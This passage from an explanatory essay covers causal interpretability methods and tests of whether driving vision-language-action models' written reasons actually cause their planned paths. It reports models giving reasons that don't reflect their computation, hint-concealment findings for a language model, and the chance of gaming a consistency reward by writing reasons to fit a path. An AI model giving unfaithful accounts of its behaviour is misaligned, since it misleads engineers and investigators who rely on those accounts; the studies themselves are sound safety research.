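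Another remedy is to require a set that is both sufficient and necessary, so that masking it changes the classification. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX to find such sets, which are generally larger. None of its medical images had multiple explanations, so the problem may be less common in some fields.

Masking also works on networks that control machines. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of a robot's camera images and measure how much its next movement changes. They then calculate what share of the most influential regions is irrelevant background, such as shadows or the colour of a wall, and report that this share predicts how well the robot performs in new conditions. Someone still has to decide what is irrelevant for each task. A shadow can be ignored when a robot stacks cups, but on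 a road it may be the first sign of a pedestrian behind a van.

### Changing a network from the inside

Engineers can also intervene on a network's activations, the values it computes between its input and its output. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and save some of its activations. They then run it on a second input, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and see whether the output changes.

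Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant of this in 2022 to find where a language model retrieves facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which made the model lose the correct answer, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last word of the name was especially effective at recovering the answer.

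This shows that the activations can carry the information, but not that editing those layers is the best way to correct a false fact. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the locations this method identified barely predicted which layers were best to edit. An engineer who has traced a detector's mistake to one layer therefore shouldn't assume that it is the right layer to change.

Disabling components one at a time can also make an important component look unimportant, because redundant components may take over its job. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found components that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these, other components took over part of the job, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's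 hadn't.

### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Patching shows that some activations matter, but engineers also want to know what they represent. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to test this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They write down an algorithm that the network might be following, match each of its variables to some of the activations, and check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations.

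Suppose a network decides when a car should brake, and engineers suspect that it works out the stopping distance and compares it with the distance to the obstacle. With the grip from the first foggy crash, a car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20. The engineers choose two situations in which the network doesn't brake:

| Situation | Speed | Stopping distance | Distance to obstacle | Brake? |
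|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m/s | 10 m | 30 m | No |
| B | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | No |
| A, with the stopping distance from B | 10 m/s | 40 m | 30 m | Yes |

Researchers run the network on input A, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the stopping distance with those from a run on input B. If their theory is right, the network should now brake, although it did not brake in either original run. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

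Networks often spread a variable over many activations. Geiger and colleagues later developed distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation of the activations that isolates the variable. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used a version of it to study how Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, computes whether a price falls within a given range. Their results supported the hypothesis that the model checks the price separately against the lower and upper limits.

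Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a serious objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). The definition of causal abstraction allows any mapping between activations and variables, not just a rotation. They prove that unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. For example, they assume that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that suitable activations can produce every possible output.

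In the braking network, for example, the activations may contain the speed and the distance to the obstacle even if the network never computes a stopping distance. A sufficiently complicated mapping could calculate the stopping distance from these two numbers, make the swap, and then choose activations that lead to braking. Every swap would turn out as predicted, but the mapping, not the network, would be calculating the stopping distance. Sutter and colleagues obtained 100% accuracy this way with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

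One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations, which can't do much calculation. As Sutter and colleagues point out, this assumes that networks store information in a correspondingly simple way. The assumption often seems to hold, but in 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues, including Geiger, described small networks that store sequences in a way no such mapping can capture.

The objection resembles an old argument by Hilary Putnam that even a rock carries out every simple computation, if one may match its physical states to the computation's steps in any way. In a more philosophical reply in 2025, Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard connected the question of what a system computes to generalisation and prediction. On this view, a good account of the braking network should predict what it will do in situations not used to find the mapping.

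The replies don't refute the theorem, but they suggest how to use the method sensibly. Engineers who rely on it in a safety case should state which mappings they allowed, test the result on new kinds of situation, and repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the random network does equally well, they can't conclude anything about the trained one from the result. Even a good result may cover only part of what the network does.

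Complete causal explanations of large models are not yet possible. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team would turn to safety work with benefits expected within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic is building monitors on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even a fluent translation must be tested before it counts as a causal explanation, by changing the activity it describes and checking that the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

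### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes. This result is a theoretical reason to expect that some networks contain causal knowledge worth looking for.

In the processor example, either heat causes a backlog of camera frames or the backlog causes the heat, and ordinary driving data can't show which. Suppose a car should rely on its camera if the chance of late detection is below 10% and slow down otherwise. If heat causes the backlog, cooling the processor lowers that chance to 7%, and the car should rely on the camera. If the backlog causes the heat, the chance stays at 14% after cooling, and the car should slow down. A car that makes the right choice after every such change must be acting on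 the right causal graph, and an observer can work out the graph from its choices. The observer can also recover probabilities by varying the mixture of changes until the car switches decisions.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects the outcome, but not the other variables on which the outcome depends.
- No single decision is best under all conditions.
- The agent chooses optimally after a very wide range of changes to the environment, including random mixtures of them.

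It then holds for almost all environments, where "almost all" has the same meaning as in Bareinboim and colleagues' result about the three levels of causal question. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model. The first assumption excludes much of driving, because a car that brakes changes what the cars behind it do.

*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, deals with decisions that do change the environment. They proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. The more steps its goals can have, the more accurate the predictions an observer can extract from its behaviour. The proof assumes that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. It doesn't apply to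 agents that look only one step ahead.

Neither theorem implies that an agent can report its model. Similarly, cyclists adjust to wind and slopes, but few can correctly describe how they steer. In both theorems, an outside observer reconstructs the model from the agent's choices, perhaps after a huge number of tests. The theorems don't establish where the agent stores this knowledge, or whether the part of the system that writes text can access it.

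The model represents the environment, but why a car braked depends on the car's own computation. A car could therefore have an exact model of how fog affects visibility and still give a false account of why it braked. If a car fails whenever fog impairs its cameras, it isn't robust to that change, so the theorems give no reason to think that it has learned what fog does.

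## Written reasons produced by driving models

Some driving models give a written reason for their behaviour every time they plan a path. A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and outputs both a path for the car and text such as "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". This text is easy to produce and resembles the explanation that a passenger or an accident investigator wants. Researchers have begun to test whether such reasons are true, because a model can learn to write convincing ones by imitation.

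### From images to a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one such model, which receives images from the car's cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A language model that can also process images writes a short reason. A second network then plans the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a series of accelerations and steering curves. The software uses these to calculate where the car will be at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds.

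The reason comes before the path, so the probability of producing a particular pair is

$$P(\text{reason} \mid \text{images})\; P(\text{path} \mid \text{reason}, \text{images})$$

with the car's recent motion left out for brevity. The images appear in both factors. The network that plans the path can use the reason, but it can also use the images directly, so it could learn to ignore the reason altogether.

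### Training on chains of causation

NVIDIA needed driving examples with written reasons, but found the existing ones poor. Some reasons were vague ("be cautious"), some mentioned irrelevant things such as sunny weather, and others cited events that hadn't happened yet, because the annotators had seen the whole video. NVIDIA therefore split annotation into two stages. Annotators first watched the two seconds before the driver reacted and marked anything that might matter. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking it to what they had marked. The language model GPT-5 labelled most of the 700,000 clips in a similar way.

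NVIDIA calls these sentences "chains of causation". But nobody asked the drivers why they braked or tested what else would have made them brake, so the labels are themselves post-hoc explanations of human driving. They are probably right when a car stops behind another car, but less certain when a driver slows down on a street with a cyclist, a bend and a speed bump.

The model first learns to imitate the labels and the recorded paths. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that the model may still cite things that aren't in the scene or write a reason that contradicts its path. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is for a path that is smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. The second is a score from 0 to 5 that a separate AI model gives for how well the reason matches the label. The third is 1 if the path matches the reason in both speed and steering,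 and 0 otherwise. This training improved the agreement between reasons and paths by 37%.

However, a model can earn the agreement reward either by making the path follow the reason or by basing the path on the images and writing a reason to match.

Learning to write reasons improved the model's driving. On difficult scenes, the best of its six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. Practice at writing reasons may have taught the network to extract more information from the images, so the improvement doesn't show that any particular reason affected the path that came with it.

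### Two claims in one sentence

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that a written reason implies two claims. "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian" implies that the path depends on this reason and that the pedestrian is what mattered in the scene. Either claim can be false while the other is true. If the planning network responds to the pedestrian in the images but does not use the text, the pedestrian mattered but the reason had no effect on the path.

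The causal graph has the same shape as the one for the foggy crash. The images directly affect both the reason and the path, and the reason may also affect the path. Because the images are a confounder, reasons and paths will agree to some extent even if the reason has no effect on the path. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to change the reason and keep the images the same.

Researchers had already used this approach on language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into the reasoning or cut it short, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time.

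### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reason, edited that reason, and had the model plan a path from the edited version with everything else unchanged. The five kinds of edit were deleting the text, replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserting the decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision, and negating the decision with a fixed template.

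Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. If d is the average distance between the new path and the original one, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Blanking the cameras moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, and the table gives the effect of each edit as a share of that shift. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes, and both Alpamayo models used PhysicalAI-AV.

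| Edit to the reason | AutoVLA (DriveLM) | AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | ORION (DriveLM) | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19% | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced with filler | 17% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision from another scene | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision rewritten | 8% | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by whether text was present than by what it meant. In training, AutoVLA's path normally came after a written reason, so leaving the reason out may disrupt the model simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

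Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but its largest response was only 19.46% of the camera effect. A false reason can change this model's path, but deleting the reason moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. On average, the path would have been much the same without a reason, so by the but-for test the reason usually isn't a cause of the path.

It is hard to judge whether 19% is a small response, because how far the path should move depends on the edit. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and an edit changes "keep going" to "stop". If the car followed the edit and braked gently, at 3 metres per second squared, its path would end about 47 metres short of the original. If the edit changed "nudge right" to "nudge left", a car that followed it might move only a metre or two. Manalu and colleagues average over such cases, and they measure how far the path moved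 but not whether it moved in the direction the edited reason described.

Ignoring a false reason can also be good driving. If the images show a pedestrian but the written reason is that the road is clear, the car should still stop. But the text isn't what keeps the pedestrian safe in that case, so it shouldn't count as the explanation for stopping.

Alpamayo-1.5's greater sensitivity to meaning may come from reinforcement learning or from a newer language model. Manalu and colleagues describe the released Alpamayo-R1 as having had only the imitation stage of training, and they regard the two models as otherwise the same, but NVIDIA lists a newer language model inside Alpamayo-1.5.

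### Does the path go the way the reason states?

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with the paths that accompanied them. For every reason that committed the car to going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Typical sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
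| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's reasons predict its paths well, although changing their content has little effect on the paths. This is possible because the reason and the path have common causes. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as the images, and an instruction to turn left can produce both the text "turn left" and a path to the left. The text then resembles the second fog sensor in the earlier example, which always agreed with the car's behaviour although the program never read it. AutoVLA's text can therefore be used to forecast where the car will go, but correcting the text is unlikely to correct the steering.

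Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Its path responds to changes in meaning but matches the stated direction no more often than a coin toss would. This may be because the text affects speed more than steering. The edits changed decisions about both speed and steering, and the measure of path change combines the two.

The test may also be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Many of their sideways decisions are "nudges", which NVIDIA defines as brief moves around an obstacle before the car returns to its original position in the lane. The nudge may be over by the end of the path. At 15 metres per second the path is 96 metres long, and on a left-hand bend with a radius of one kilometre it would end 4.6 metres to the left of the car's starting direction. A car that correctly nudged right on that bend would probably count as having gone left. AutoVLA's large gap suggests that its reasons were mostly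 about turns, for which the endpoint is a good test. A fairer test for nudges would compare the path with the centre of the lane at the moment the car passes the obstacle.

Some of the contradictions are real, however. Manalu and colleagues show a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that the car should nudge right to clear construction barriers, but the path didn't reflect this.

### Removing the object that the reason names

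Manalu and colleagues tested whether the named object mattered by removing it from the images. They located the object in every relevant camera view, erased it with an image-editing program that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left visible traces. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path.

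None of the new reasons described the removed object as still present, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the paths didn't always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 originally wrote "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". With the truck gone, it wrote that the car should nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

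This is evidence against both reasons. If removing the truck left the path unchanged, the truck cited in the original reason fails the but-for test, though it could still have been one of several things that were each enough to produce the path. The new reason called for a different manoeuvre but had no visible effect either.

Manalu and colleagues inspected all these cases by hand but don't report how often the paths and the new reasons disagreed, or how often removing the object changed the path. The share of removals that changed the path would be the most useful figure, because it would show how often the named object mattered.

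### CausalDriveBench

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, test whether models know which objects matter to a driver. They sort the visible objects in a scene into three groups:

- An **active** object is one whose absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading, such as a green light that lets it proceed.
- A **dormant** object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second through a single realistic change, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road.
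- A **distractor** is visible but can't plausibly affect the car, such as a van parked well out of its way.

They used these labels to make 7,285 mostly yes-or-no questions about recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The questions cover Pearl's three levels and the identification of causes. The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general models that process images and text. Guessing would score 45.8%.

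Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, scored highest at 70.6%. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Four VLAs scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. Alpamayo-1.5 is built on Cosmos-Reason-2, so training it to drive seems to have lowered its score by 34 percentage points. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, scored only two points below the general model it was built on. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training, but they had only four pairs of driving and base models to compare.

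A model may score below chance because its answers are in the wrong format, rather than because it has causes backwards. The researchers' program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a "yes", a "no" or an option letter in it. A model that has learned to write driving decisions may have lost the ability to answer questions in that format.

Models that answered well didn't drive better. The correlation between answer accuracy and path error was −0.1, where a strong link would give a figure close to −1. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but ranked seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.5. The comparison is also between models, so it can't show whether a model's knowledge affects its own path.

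Chembu and colleagues asked models to answer questions about hypothetical changes to a scene, such as the light turning red, and to plan a path for each case. For these hypothetical cases, the planned paths were on average 4.5 metres from the reference paths, compared with 3.7 metres for the scenes as recorded. Some models overreacted to the change, and others planned almost the same path as before. In an additional test on a single scene, the researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that called for incompatible behaviour, and its path didn't change. This is consistent with text having a weak effect on paths, but one scene is very little evidence.

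### How far to trust the labels

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the causal graph for each scene, and people reviewed every one. They changed 46% of the 3,189 graphs. Most changes were to an object's causal status, and the most common was to relabel a supposed cause as a distractor. The high error rate shows that the review was necessary. It also suggests a risk, since reviewers who start from a draft may overlook plausible mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves.

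A later check of 365 questions found errors in three (0.82%). This suggests that the questions and answers match the reviewers' understanding of the scenes, but it doesn't prove that understanding correct. Whether an object was active is a counterfactual question about a drive that is already over, so the labels are expert judgements. Most are probably easy to get right, such as the judgement that a red light stops the first car in a queue.

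The labels also depart from the stated definition in cases of overdetermination, such as a car waiting behind another car at a red light. Neither the light nor the other car is active under that definition. The instructions for drafting the graphs sensibly keep both as causes, but the formula in the paper doesn't describe what the resulting labels mean.

The reference paths are less trustworthy than the labels, because a language model also produced them. The researchers checked that the paths avoid collisions and stay on the road, but many different paths would pass those checks.

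Even perfect labels would describe only what mattered to the human driver. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may brake in the same place for another reason, such as a learned tendency to slow at junctions. To test whether the model's written reasons explain its own path, researchers need interventions like those of Manalu and colleagues.

### Rewarding consistent reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train a driving model to give more faithful reasons. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. A critic called Pinocchio, a smaller AI model, checks whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification.

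They prove that passing these checks is necessary for faithfulness in a strict sense, where each step depends only on the one before it, so the images affect the path only through the text. Every step must then be consistent with the steps it came from, and a perfect judge would find no contradictions. If there is a contradiction, the model doesn't work this way.

But a model could pass all five checks even if its text had no effect on its path. It could plan the path directly from the images and separately write a description, justification and decision that fit that path.

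The strict sense is also impractical for a real car, because "turn right" doesn't contain enough information to steer round a particular corner. A usable planner also needs the images. A more practical requirement is that changing the decision changes the path to match, while the images supply the details.

Foutter and colleagues trained the critic on judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then used the critic's scores as a reward, along with the accuracy of the path. The training scenes came from the United States, and these results are for about 20,000 scenes in Germany:

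| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasons that match the labels | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio and for accurate paths | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio outperformed the reward for matching the labels because its text agreed better with the path, but its descriptions fitted the images less often (69% compared with 77%). Its path errors were about 4% larger than with a reward for accuracy alone. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes it made would have affected both the training and the scores.

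Foutter and colleagues also added hazards to 66 images, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in both its reason and its path, and for the same cause, in five scenes (7.6%). Alpamayo-1.5 did so in three (4.6%). They describe this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement.

The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 32% of scenes, but its reason did so in only 18%, so in at least nine scenes the path responded when the reason didn't. Information from the images was apparently still reaching the path without going through the text, as the proof allows. The obvious next experiment is to edit this model's reasons, as Manalu and colleagues did, to test whether the path has become more responsive to their meaning.

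### Training on counterfactuals

Another proposed fix is to train models to consider what would have prevented an accident. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested this on five small, openly available models that process images and text. They trained two versions of each model on accident videos. Both versions described what happened and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going, but one also wrote a counterfactual before choosing.

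Writing counterfactuals mostly made the models more cautious. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, recognised 46% of the cases that required a stop, up from 22%, but 45% of those in which it should have kept going, down from 59%. On ordinary videos without an accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version without counterfactuals. Further training with reinforcement learning didn't remove the difference.

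Oh and Lee then covered parts of the videos. People changed their decisions most often when the cause of the accident was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with counterfactuals, changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52% when a piece of background was hidden. This suggests that the counterfactuals didn't teach it to focus on causes. But its decisions changed so often when only background was hidden that a modest sensitivity to causes would be hard to detect.

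The extra caution may also explain why other researchers have reported better driving after counterfactual training. In a separate test on ordinary driving, the model trained with counterfactuals moved sideways by at least half a metre in 1.9% of its paths, compared with 6.6% for the model trained without them. Where the human driver had moved that far, the rates were 5.6% and 18.9%. Most recorded driving is straight ahead, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error.

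*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) reports a related problem in general models that aren't trained to drive. Eight models were asked to write simple causal chains, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Seven scored 6 to 8 out of 10 for ordinary written answers but below 2.5 for the chains, and training on 45,000 examples didn't close the gap. Many of the chains were blank or malformed, so trouble with the format may partly explain the low scores. The eighth model did almost equally well on both, so the gap isn't inevitable.

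Oh and Lee didn't test Alpamayo or any other large driving VLA, and larger models might learn more from counterfactuals. Their results do show that a counterfactual sentence in a model's output isn't evidence of counterfactual reasoning. To show such reasoning, the model has to respond differently when someone removes the cause it names.

### Are these models on the road?

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page, updated in August 2026, the published Alpamayo models run in data centres, not in customers' cars. Developers use them to train smaller models that fit in a car's computer. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with these smaller models in late 2026 or early 2027. The company has driven a test car with Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, but the studies described here tested published research models, not the software of any production car. They also didn't include NVIDIA's newest and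 largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026.

NVIDIA recommends using the written reasons for safety work, including finding out whether perception, reasoning or action caused a failure. The reasons alone can't support that diagnosis. Suppose a car hits a stopped truck after its model writes "Keep speed since the lane is clear". An engineer could be wrong to conclude that the model failed to see the truck and that better perception would have prevented the crash, because the planning network might have detected the truck in the images and still chosen a bad path.

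The engineer can rerun the model with the same images and random numbers, but replace its written reason with one that mentions the truck and the need to stop. If the path still leads into the truck, correcting the text would not have prevented the crash. The engineer has to run this test on the small model that was in the car, because a small model can learn to copy a larger one's sentences and paths without learning the same connection between them.
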